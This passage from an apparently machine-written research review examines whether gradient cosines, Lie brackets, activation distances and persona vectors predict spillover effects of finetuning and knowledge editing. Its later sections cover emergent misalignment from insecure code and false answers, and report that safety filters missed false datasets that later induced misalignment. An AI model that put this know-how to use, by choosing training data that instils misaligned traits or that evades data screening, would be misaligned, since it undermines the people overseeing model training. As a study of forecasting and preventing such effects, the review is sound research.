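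Averaging may explain part of the failure. Finetuning on SST-2 trains a model to label reviews as positive or negative. If a step moves the activations for the two kinds of review in opposite directions, the movements can cancel in the average, even if each lies along the steering vector. Data that show only one trait, such as insecure code, should cause less cancellation, so the match might be better. Still, the result shows that a steering vector is not a safe substitute for a gradient step.

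### Order effects and the Lie bracket

Developers often finetune a model on several datasets in turn. To first order, the order doesn't matter, because both orders add the same two steps. But the first step also changes the gradient that the second step uses. For one plain gradient step on each of two behaviours,

endpoint of A then B − endpoint of B then A ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The term H_B g_A describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move along A's gradient, and H_A g_B describes how A's gradient changes as they move along B's. Their difference is the *Lie bracket* of the two gradient fields.

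Suppose a model has parameters *x* and *y*, both starting at zero. A's loss is *x*, B's loss is *y* + 2*xy*, and the learning rate is 0.1. The starting gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is zero.

- If A comes first, *x* falls to −0.1. This shrinks B's gradient from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8), and the second step ends at (−0.1, −0.08).
- If B comes first, *y* falls to −0.1. A's gradient is still (1, 0), and the second step ends at (−0.1, −0.1).

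The endpoints differ by (0, 0.02), which equals the bracket, (0, 2), multiplied by η² = 0.01. Training on A and B interact here even though their gradients are perpendicular.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the gap between the endpoints as a share of the total movement, which is about 16% in this example. They looked for the step size at which this share reached 10%, using three task pairs in the seven models whose curvature calculations passed a numerical check. The total movement at that step size ranged from at most 0.0004 to 0.24. In 15 of 41 cases it was below 0.01, where single steps were still predictable. Within one model, the size of the bracket relative to the gradients differed by up to a factor of 15 between task pairs, so a step size that is safe for one pair may be far too large for another.

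The bracket closely matched the measured order effects when both came from the same batches. The median ratio of measured to calculated effect was 1.002, and 94% of 218 measurements were within 10% of the calculation. This mainly confirms that the expansion and the code are accurate. In an earlier version of the test, the steps used different batches from the bracket, and the results scattered by about a factor of ten. The researchers later traced almost all of this scatter to batch noise.

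### Why two tests of the bracket disagree

A useful forecast has to work on data other than the sample used to compute it. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on four further models and all ten pairs of the five tasks. They computed the bracket from 60 examples per task, took the training steps on another 60, and measured how the order of the steps changed the losses on 128 more.

The forecast failed. The predicted and actual gaps between the endpoints had a cosine of 0.9987 when the bracket and the steps used the same sample, but a median cosine of only 0.043 when they used separate samples. The squared error of the loss forecasts was 561 times that of always forecasting no effect (R² = −560). The test was also formally invalid because the planned step size fell outside the permitted range in 73 of 120 cases, far more than the quarter that the registered rules allowed. These scores cover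 only the other 47 cases.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, reports much better results for the narrower question of whether training on A then B, or on B then A, gives a lower loss on a third kind of text, E. Sweeney's rule puts A first if the dot product of E's gradient with the bracket is negative, and B first if it is positive. Sweeney compared this with a simpler cosine rule, which trains last on whichever source has the higher gradient cosine with E.

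The two rules disagree in the example above if E's loss is *y*. E's gradient is then (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with A's gradient and 1 with B's, so the cosine rule puts B last and leaves E's loss at −0.08. The dot product of E's gradient with the bracket is 2, so Sweeney's rule puts B first, which brings the loss down to −0.10.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Sweeney tested 204 combinations drawn from 17 kinds of text, such as medical abstracts, computer code and emails. The cosine rule chose the better order in 77.5% of them and the bracket in 93.6%. Averages over five runs show a similar gap in three other language models, but hardly any in an image generator:

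| Model | Gradient cosine | Lie bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.8% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 82.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| DDPM (images) | 88.9% | 91.1% |

The cosine is normally used to forecast whether training on A will change E at all, and its lower scores here are little evidence of how well it does that. Both orders include the same training on A and on B, so the first-order effects on E cancel when the two orders are compared. It is perhaps surprising that the cosine rule still beats chance.

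Conclusions about the bracket probably differ for several reasons, and the choice of batches may be the most important. Sweeney measured the final loss on held-out data, but used the same training batches for both orders. The predicted and actual gaps between endpoints pointed in almost the same direction, as they did for Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko when the bracket and the steps shared a sample. Sweeney's one-step results therefore don't show that a bracket computed on one sample predicts the gap when training on another.

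The scoring also differed. Sweeney scored only the sign of the effect, which guessing gets right 50% of the time, while R² also falls with errors of size. A forecast that got every sign right but made every effect 25 times too large would have an R² of about −575. However, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's forecasts had the wrong direction as well as the wrong size, as the cosine of 0.043 shows.

Sweeney also used pilot data to choose each model's step size, which affected accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the bracket was right 84% of the time at a learning rate of 0.003 but only 56% at 0.0003. Most of Sweeney's language-model tests trained just two weight matrices in the final layer, whereas Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's LoRAs covered the attention layers throughout the model. When Sweeney trained the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell to 80.9%.

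Accuracy also declined with longer training. In 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B, a bracket computed once at the start correctly predicted the sign of the order effect 93.0% of the time after one step on each source, 81.5% after 20 steps and 65.3% after 50. The prediction can thus remain correct despite some change in the gradients, but it becomes unreliable well before the end of a typical finetuning run.

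### Why the cosine depends on the coordinates

Differently scaled pairs of LoRA matrices can give the same model but different gradients. Here, B and A refer to the two matrices, no longer to two behaviours. According to the formulas in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A doubles the gradient for A and halves the gradient for B.

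Suppose the gradients of two behaviours each have only two non-zero entries, the first for A and the second for B. If these are (1, 1) for one behaviour and (1, −1) for the other, the cosine is zero. Halving A and doubling B changes them to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which gives a cosine of 3.75/4.25 ≈ 0.88. Halving B and doubling A instead would give −0.88. The gradient cosine for the same model can therefore be strongly positive, zero or strongly negative, depending on how A and B are scaled.

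The new angle reflects a real change in how training behaves. With plain gradient descent on the rescaled matrices, a small step on one behaviour will change the other's loss, although it would not have done so before the rescaling. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) likewise notes that pairs of matrices with the same product can follow different training paths. A cosine computed in the coordinates used for training can still be a valid forecast for that training, but it is not a fixed property of the two behaviours, so researchers should be careful when comparing it across models or training setups.

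At the usual starting point for LoRA, B is zero, which makes the gradient for A zero too. Doubling or halving the matrices then cannot change the cosine, but other ways of rewriting A still can. The problem also affects attention layers, which multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix and can be rescaled in the same way. In 66 cases, Kim ranked the attention heads (parallel units within a layer) by the size of their gradients. In the median case, rescaling replaced two of the top three heads without changing any of the model's predictions. Kim did not test the angles between different tasks' gradients, so it remains uncertain how much gradient cosines vary in practice.

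One remedy is to compare the products BA, as *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) does for finetuned models. Their similarity doesn't depend on how scale is divided between B and A, but the products exist only after training. Before training, a researcher could use the gradient for the full weight matrix, though LoRA generally cannot update the weights exactly along that gradient.

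### Why Adam weakens the forecast

Because Adam rescales updates, a gradient forecast can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the loss gradients for two behaviours are g_A = (1, 0.01) and g_B = (−0.1, 1). Their dot product is −0.09, so a small plain gradient step on A should raise B's loss. But Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, along (−1, −1), which to first order lowers B's loss by 0.9 times the learning rate.

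Sweeney's results suggest this matters in practice. With AdamW, the bracket's accuracy was 47.7% after 5 steps on each source, 51.3% after 10, 57.1% after 20 and 46.7% after 50, which is close to guessing. A version that accounted for Adam's internal state reached 59.6% after 10 steps.

Averaging past gradients, as Adam and the simpler momentum method do, also lets an early batch influence more later steps than a late one. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that order effects then grow in proportion to the learning rate, not its square, within a fixed stretch of training. The bracket leaves out this larger effect. In Sweeney's measurements, halving the learning rate would cut the variance due to batch order by a factor of 16 for plain gradient descent, but only by about 4 for momentum and 3.6 for AdamW.

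### What small approximation errors mean

Evidence from larger models looks more encouraging at first. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, wanted to estimate how each training task affects a model without retraining it on every combination of tasks. They replaced the model's outputs with a first-order approximation and measured the error. The average relative error was 1.0% for an image classifier, 2.4% for a small transformer learning arithmetic with remainders, and 0.4% for simulated robot control. They also report these errors for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on film reviews and on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up:

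| Model | SST-2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

These numbers support using the approximation as a low-compute way to estimate outputs close to a known starting point. Zhang, Duan and Zhang also prove that their method finds parameters with nearly the lowest training loss in the region searched, if the error stays small throughout that region.

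But the results for the larger models probably provide little evidence about finetuning. The experiments on these two datasets changed the worked examples in the prompt, not the weights, so the approximation describes how outputs respond to changes in the numbers that represent the prompt. A model could respond almost linearly to such changes but quite differently to a change in its weights.

The errors are also relative to the whole output rather than to its change. If finetuning moves an output from 20 to 20.2, a forecast of no change has a relative error of only about 1%, although it misses the entire effect. For spillover, the relevant measure is the error relative to the change of 0.2.

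Small errors also did not guarantee good forecasts of how training data affect a model. For the arithmetic transformers, the paper compared several methods' predictions with the results of actually training on different subsets of the data. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over training, reached a rank correlation of only 0.17 for addition and 0.32 for a quadratic formula. The paper's own method, which allows for interactions between parts of the data, reached 0.30 and 0.52.

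Curvature seems to be part of the reason the forecasts lose accuracy. As the transformer trained on the quadratic formula, the curvature of its loss kept growing, and the rank correlation of a forecast that adds up the separate effects of each part of the data eventually fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed fairly steady with training methods that limit curvature.

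## Gradient similarity compared with observed transfer between facts and tasks

Researchers compared gradients with training results in multi-task learning before they used gradients to study facts and traits in language models. In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks at once. The tasks share most of its parameters, so training on one can help or hurt another.

### Gradient conflict and task affinity

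Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two tasks' gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. To first order, a step on either task then raises the other's loss. The average of the two gradients is still the right direction for lowering the average loss, so they don't consider conflict harmful by itself. They expect it to harm training when it coincides with strong curvature and a large difference in the gradients' lengths. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the first-order estimate overstates the gain on that gradient's task and understates the damage to the other.

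PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g_A·g_B is negative, it replaces g_A with g_A − (g_A·g_B/‖g_B‖²) g_B. For g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.6, 0.8), the new g_A is (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g_B.

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted to know which tasks should share a network. Instead of comparing angles, they took a step on task A, measured task B's loss again, and undid the step. Their affinity score is

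affinity of A for B = 1 − (B's loss after the step on A) / (B's loss before it).

If a gradient step on A lowers B's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. To first order, the affinity equals η g_A·g_B divided by B's loss, so it contains the same dot product as the gradient cosine. But it also depends on the gradients' lengths and the curvature, and A's affinity to B can differ from B's affinity to A.

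They tested both scores on nine yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained one network on all nine, recorded the scores during training, and used them to divide the attributes among two, three or four new networks. The table gives the sum of the nine error rates, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For a single network trained on all nine attributes, the sum was 50.00.

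| Basis for the division | Two networks | Three networks | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 |
| Look-ahead affinity | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| Exhaustive search | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 |

The look-ahead score did better than gradient cosine for every number of networks tested, but only the gap with three networks was large, and 0.77 of its 1.11 points came from a single attribute. With three networks, dividing the attributes by gradient cosine was worse than not dividing them at all. The look-ahead score achieved about half of the possible improvement with two networks and about a third with four. On Taskonomy, a larger dataset of indoor scenes, the two scores led to equally good groups.

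Fifty and colleagues also found that the best task groups depended on the training settings. When they chose the best groups at twice the usual learning rate and then trained at the usual rate, accuracy was 1.2% to 3.2% lower than with the best groups for the usual rate. A gradient cosine computed before training is the same for both learning rates, so it cannot predict this difference. Affinities also changed during training, and scores from only the first quarter gave worse groups than scores from the whole run.

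*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a more recent score, which multiplies task B's gradient by the actual parameter update for task A and divides the result by B's loss. This score should handle optimisers such as Adam better, but it may still differ in scale from the real gain.

Even a good forecast of training loss may not predict performance on new inputs. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) studied this in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, using several image datasets and a language benchmark. More gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation, but it had little or no correlation with how well a task generalised. In one experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of clothing alongside a second task. It generalised better than a single-task network when the second task used more clothing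 pictures with correct labels, and worse when the labels were random. These differences appeared early in training, between networks with the same training loss. Spillover tests also use new inputs, so a gradient forecast could fail on them too.

### GradSim and edited facts

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2024) appears to be the first systematic comparison between gradient cosines and the side effects of knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model's weights. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for example, the model should also conclude that he speaks Arabic. Such consequences are called ripple effects. Editing methods usually install the new fact more than 90% of the time, but the related facts change to match less than half the time.

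Their score, GradSim, is

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

Here *x* is the fact to edit and *y* is a related fact. Each has a question *q* and the model's original answer *a*, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "United States", or "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "English". P is the probability of the answer. The gradient of the loss, −log P, points opposite to the gradient of P, and reversing both gradients leaves their cosine unchanged. GradSim therefore equals the cosine between the two facts' loss gradients, and a researcher can compute it before the edit.

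Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B using ROME and MEMIT, two methods that locate the layers where a model seems to store a fact and directly change their weights. They measured ripple effects by how often the model gave the correct new answer to the related question and by how much the log-probability of that answer rose. GradSim's Pearson correlation with these measures (how well a straight line fits the relationship) was as high as 0.85.

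However, the results formed two clusters, which the paper attributes to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the score barely predicts the order within each one. GradSim also had no significant correlation with changes to facts that should have stayed the same. The paper interprets this as confirming that GradSim matters where knowledge should change, but it is a serious weakness for forecasting unwanted side effects.

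They also examined three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so GradSim correctly forecast that they would change together, although logically they should not.
- **Repeating the new answer.** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model may answer "Syria". For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
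- **Other languages.** When they edited a fact in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language, the change often failed to carry over to the other. The gradient cosines between languages were mostly near zero.

The abstract links all three failures to very low GradSim, but only the failure across languages fits this explanation well. For negation, the problem was high similarity between statements that should have different answers.

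#### A comparison with activations

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with a simpler score, the cosine between a model's activations for two facts at one middle layer. They used five editing methods and 1,000 pairs of facts per model. In each pair, they edited one fact and used the other, which could be about an unrelated subject, as a control. They measured how much the edit changed the log-probability of the control fact's original answer, and how much it changed the model's raw outputs for the control question. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods.

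| Model | Effect measured | GradSim | Activation cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Raw outputs | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Raw outputs | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | Raw outputs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

The activation cosine correlated more strongly with observed transfer than GradSim did in every case, and GradSim's correlation was weakest in the largest model. Both sets of correlations may be higher than they would be for typical facts, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects.

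The test also measures only the size of a change, while a gradient cosine predicts both size and direction. A cosine of −0.5 predicts a larger change than a cosine of 0 if the gradients have equal lengths, but it ranks lower. Measuring only size may also explain why GradSim had some success here but none on the facts that Qin and colleagues wanted to preserve. If high GradSim accompanied large rises for some facts and large falls for others, it would correlate with the size of the change but not with the signed change.

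### Why closeness helps some facts and harms others

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the related facts that should change after an edit from those that should not. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

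Huang and colleagues then compared these rates with two measures of closeness, both taken before the edit: the gradient cosine, using only the edited layer's parameters, and the cosine between the facts' *keys*. A key is the vector that enters the edited weight matrix when the model processes a fact, and the matrix's output helps determine the answer. They sorted the edits into thirds by each measure.

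For facts that should change, success was highest when their keys, which are activations, were moderately close to the edited fact's key, and could fall when they were very close. For facts that should stay the same, damage rose with closeness, but the clearest warning sign was tight clustering among their own keys. Higher gradient cosines, by contrast, went with more successful changes for most editing methods, but had a weaker relation to damage. These are correlations between naturally occurring groups of facts, so something else about the facts could be responsible.

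A simplified edit shows how this pattern could arise. Suppose all keys have length 1, and the edit must change the output for the key **k** by a unit vector **r**. The smallest change to the matrix that does this is **r**·**k**ᵀ. It moves the output for another fact by *c***r**, where *c* is the cosine between that fact's key and **k**. The table shows how far that output ends up from where it should be.

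| Change the other fact needs | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same change, **r** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| No change | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A change of the same length, 60 degrees from **r** | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Greater closeness helps in the first row and harms in the second. In the third, moderate closeness works best, because a very close key receives almost the full change intended for the other fact. DiCaprio's nationality and language may be an example. His nationality must change to "Syria" and his language to "Arabic". A model that gives "Syria" as his language has carried over too much of the nationality change.

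Editing both facts together only partly solves the problem. A single matrix M must map the keys **k**₁ and **k**₂ to the desired outputs **v**₁ and **v**₂, so **v**₁ − **v**₂ = M(**k**₁ − **k**₂). Two keys of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart. If the desired outputs are 1 apart, M must stretch the difference between the keys by a factor of 2.2. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 7.1. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for many facts. A matrix that stretches small differences this much is also likely to disturb other facts with similar keys.

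The same simplified layer shows why gradients and keys can disagree. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product **e**·**k**ᵀ, where **e** describes how the loss responds to the matrix's output. The gradient cosine for two facts is then

cos(**e**₁, **e**₂) × cos(**k**₁, **k**₂).

If the keys have a cosine of 0.9 but **e**₁ and **e**₂ are perpendicular, the gradient cosine is zero. To first order, changing one fact doesn't change the probability of the other's answer. But the other fact's output moves by 0.9 of the intended change, and an edit strong enough to replace an answer may well be too large for the first-order approximation to hold. This could help explain why gradient cosines were only weakly related to damage, and why activations better predicted the size of the side effects.

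### Gradients of insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients on 400 insecure code examples from Betley and colleagues' experiments with gradients on 400 "educational" examples from their control dataset. The control has identical answers, but the user asks for the vulnerabilities, and finetuning on it did not produce emergent misalignment.

Giordani computed each example's gradient in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any finetuning on the insecure code. The gradient covered one weight matrix in the final attention layer, which has about 26 million entries, less than a thousandth of the model's parameters. Giordani subtracted the mean gradient from each one and calculated the cosine between every pair. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or had negative cosines.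 Giordani interprets this as evidence that the two datasets push the model in different and possibly opposing directions, and that insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training.

The negative cosines are weak evidence that the original gradients oppose each other, because subtracting the mean tends to create negative cosines. Suppose the average gradients of two equally large datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so a small step on either dataset would lower the loss on both. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The same happens with any two groups of equal size whose averages differ. But training uses the original gradients, including the part they share, which could be large here because the answers are identical.

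The separation shows that the wording of the request consistently affects the gradient even when the answer stays the same, but not whether the model responded to the user's intent or to more superficial features. Giordani's sample educational requests, for instance, all include a note about legitimate purposes, and this repeated wording could also separate the clusters. Giordani acknowledges that differences in dataset structure could explain the result and calls the evidence suggestive. Comparing two harmless ways of wording the same request would help test this.

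The separation between the two datasets' gradients does not predict spillover either, because datasets with clearly separate gradients can still have the same effect on a third behaviour. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a dot product of 1 with (0, 1). A forecast of emergent misalignment would also need the gradient for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If gradients explain the difference in the datasets' effects, a step on insecure code should raise the probability of those answers more than a step on the educational examples does.

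### Similar text with different gradients

*GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar texts have similar gradients, using 500 pairs of sentences from a benchmark of textual similarity. For each pair, the researchers calculated the cosine between the sentences' embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and the cosine between their LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B. The two cosines had little correlation, which suggests that comparing texts cannot replace comparing gradients. The result agrees with Awasthi and colleagues' finding in small models that the distance between inputs is a poor general predictor of spillover.

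Sridharan and colleagues divided finetuning data into clusters with similar gradients, trained a separate LoRA on each, and chose one LoRA for each new input. Gradient clusters gave higher accuracy than embedding clusters in all six combinations of two Llama models and three datasets, by 1.6 to 13.9 percentage points. The largest difference was for Llama-2-7B on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where accuracy was 46.8% with gradient clusters and 32.9% with embedding clusters.

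The advantage may depend on the details of the method as well as its use of gradients. With both models, an earlier method that clusters compressed gradients and combines the answers of several LoRAs did slightly worse than embedding clusters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

The text also contains much more information about gradients than the sentence pairs suggest. Sridharan and colleagues trained a small classifier that uses only the text to choose a LoRA for each new input, and it was right 99.4% of the time. Choosing the cluster with the closest average embedding was right 95.1% of the time. The clusters often mixed subjects, and some combined finance and programming. Overall similarity may therefore be a poor guide to whether two texts have similar gradients, even though a classifier can learn which features of a text matter.

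## Activation distances measured before finetuning

For edited facts, the cosine between activations predicted side effects better than GradSim did. Researchers have tried using similar activation comparisons to predict the effects of finetuning. Some try to predict which traits will change, and others which prompts will bring out the change. These are different problems, as the example of a single weight matrix shows.

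As in the simplified edit of one fact, suppose finetuning on one prompt adds α**d**·**k**ᵀ to the matrix, where **k** is the prompt's key, **d** is the direction in which the output moves, and α is the size of the change. On another prompt, with key **q**, the output's movement along a trait direction **t** is

α × (**k**·**q**) × (**d**·**t**).

The product **k**·**q** depends on how similar the two prompts are, and **d**·**t** on how much of the trait the model is learning. If **k**·**q** is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.1 for another, the trait moves nine times as far on the first. If **d**·**t** is zero, the trait doesn't move on any prompt. Real finetuning adds up many such changes, with non-linear steps between the layers, so the two effects won't separate this neatly.

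### Persona vectors and the projection difference

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried to predict which traits finetuning on a dataset would change. A persona vector is a direction for one trait. An automated procedure builds it by comparing answers given under instructions that encourage the trait with answers given under instructions that suppress it. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

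The *projection difference* compares a dataset's answers with the answers the untrained model would give:

projection difference = average of [**a**(x, y) − **a**(x, y′)]·**v** / ‖**v**‖.

Here x is a training prompt, y is the answer in the dataset, y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt, and **v** is the persona vector. The vector **a** is the mean activation over the answer's tokens at a chosen layer. Suppose **v**/‖**v**‖ is (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with mean activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5, and the model's own answer, with mean activation (2, 1), has a projection of 2, so this example contributes 5 − 2 = 3 to the average.

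Subtracting the model's own answer removes much of the prompt's effect. For example, a question about poisons may push activations towards "evil" even if the answer is harmless. The subtraction also resembles what training does. At the model's output, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is the vector for the training token minus the average vector for the tokens the model would have chosen. If the dataset contains only answers the model would have written, the projection difference is close to zero and training has little to change.

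Chen and colleagues reported that the projection difference correlated with how strongly the finetuned model later showed the trait, and they proposed using such projections to flag suspicious datasets before training. They also reported a correlation for the finetuning shift, which can be measured only after training. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes this second correlation as strong. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports similar evidence from models finetuned with a trait vector added to their activations. After finetuning, reductions in activation along a trait direction tracked the scores for that trait.

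Forecasting from persona vectors requires that a direction measured before finetuning still represents the same trait afterwards. This seems plausible because Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait directions early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and these still steered the model after all of its later training.

### False answers that contain nothing harmful

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors can be used to predict misalignment when the finetuning data look harmless. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After finetuning on the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most severe.

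Before training, each dataset was passed through the model and its activations were projected onto eight persona vectors. In every domain, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the dataset's level of wrongness. After training, the finetuned models' activations on neutral questions had shifted most along the same three vectors. The projections therefore predicted which traits would shift most, at least in activations.

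The projections predicted the amount of misalignment less well. In a second experiment, the researchers took 12 recent facts and made two datasets for each, both asserting the same false version. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two datasets had similar projections on all eight vectors.

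Both versions had higher projections than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Of the two text filters, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and a GPT-4o judge at most 1.2%, though both flagged 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors thus detected the falsehood, which the filters missed, but not how much harm it would do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of true data rather than of the model's own answers, so they tested a close variant of the projection difference.

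In the first experiment, the researchers also used a simpler signal. Before finetuning, they measured how much probability the model gave to wrong answers compared with correct ones. This measure of disbelief correlated above 0.8 with later misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions in each of the four domains. But it cannot separate the two versions of a false fact either, because before finetuning the model disbelieves the same fact in both. Within each version, the best predictor was how strongly the model still represented the true fact *after* finetuning, with correlations of 0.96 for the instructed version and 0.80 for the other, excluding one outlying fact about Pluto.

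### Overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation of why learning to write insecure code would strengthen harmful traits. Language models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. The features' directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular. If **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, the activation is approximately

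**h** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

The derivation has three steps:

1. Finetuning on insecure code moves the activation along the direction of an insecure-code feature, so Δ**h** ≈ α**d**_insecure.
2. The strength of any other feature j is roughly the dot product of the activation with **d**ⱼ.
3. The strength of feature j therefore changes by Δfⱼ ≈ α **d**ⱼ·**d**_insecure.

If the feature directions have length 1 and a "toxic" feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the insecure-code feature, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 10 also strengthens the toxic feature by 2.

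This derivation gives the **d**·**t** part of the formula for a single matrix and leaves out **k**·**q**. Its first step describes activations on insecure code, but emergent misalignment appears on questions that contain no code, so a full explanation would also have to include why the change carries over to those prompts. The second step is a simplification because features often register only above a threshold, which a small push may not reach.

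#### Tests with sparse autoencoders

Minegishi and colleagues found the features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They showed the model code followed by a request to classify it as secure or insecure, and recorded the features active at the last token. They chose the 100 features most correlated with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and toxic text. They took each code feature's highest cosine similarity with any toxic feature and averaged these values.

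They also used LoRA to finetune five models on each kind of code, then counted the models' misaligned answers to eight questions. The original models gave no misaligned answers.

| Model | Secure–toxic cosine | Insecure–toxic cosine | Misaligned after secure code | Misaligned after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
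| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were in every model. The gap appeared at nearly every layer Minegishi and colleagues examined and was largest in the early layers. The cosines for secure code were close to chance. In Gemma-2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 100 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05.

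The amount of misalignment is harder to predict from these numbers. Within the Gemma family, a higher insecure–toxic cosine went with more misalignment, but only three models were tested. Llama had the highest cosine and the second-lowest count of misaligned answers. The rank correlation between cosine and count across all five models is 0.30, although the models used different autoencoders, so their cosines may not be comparable. Gemma-2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after training on *secure* code, whose features were no closer to toxic ones than random directions would be.

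Results for incorrect advice were similar. In Gemma-2 2B, features for wrong health, career and legal advice had cosines of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280 with toxic features, and finetuning on these datasets led to 297, 419 and 347 misaligned answers. Features for correct advice had cosines of about 0.05, and finetuning on it led to 30 to 41 misaligned answers. The cosine separated wrong advice from correct advice, but it did not correctly rank the three kinds of wrong advice by number of misaligned answers.

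A high average cosine can come from features that appear in both groups, rather than from overlap between different features, because a feature has a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also toxic features and the rest matched only by chance, the average would be about 0.21, as in Gemma-2 2B. Training would then strengthen toxic features directly, and superposition would not be needed to explain the effect.

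Minegishi and colleagues also followed Gemma-2 2B through training. As the number of misaligned answers rose, the model's activations moved towards both insecure-code and toxic features, while their similarity to secure-code features stayed flat. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational because they did not change the distances between features to see whether misalignment changed.

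#### Removing the examples closest to toxic features

They used the geometry to choose training data. They started with a mixture of secure and insecure code, removed the half whose activations were most similar to toxic features, and finetuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average loss on insecure code, so a lower value means the model predicts that code better.

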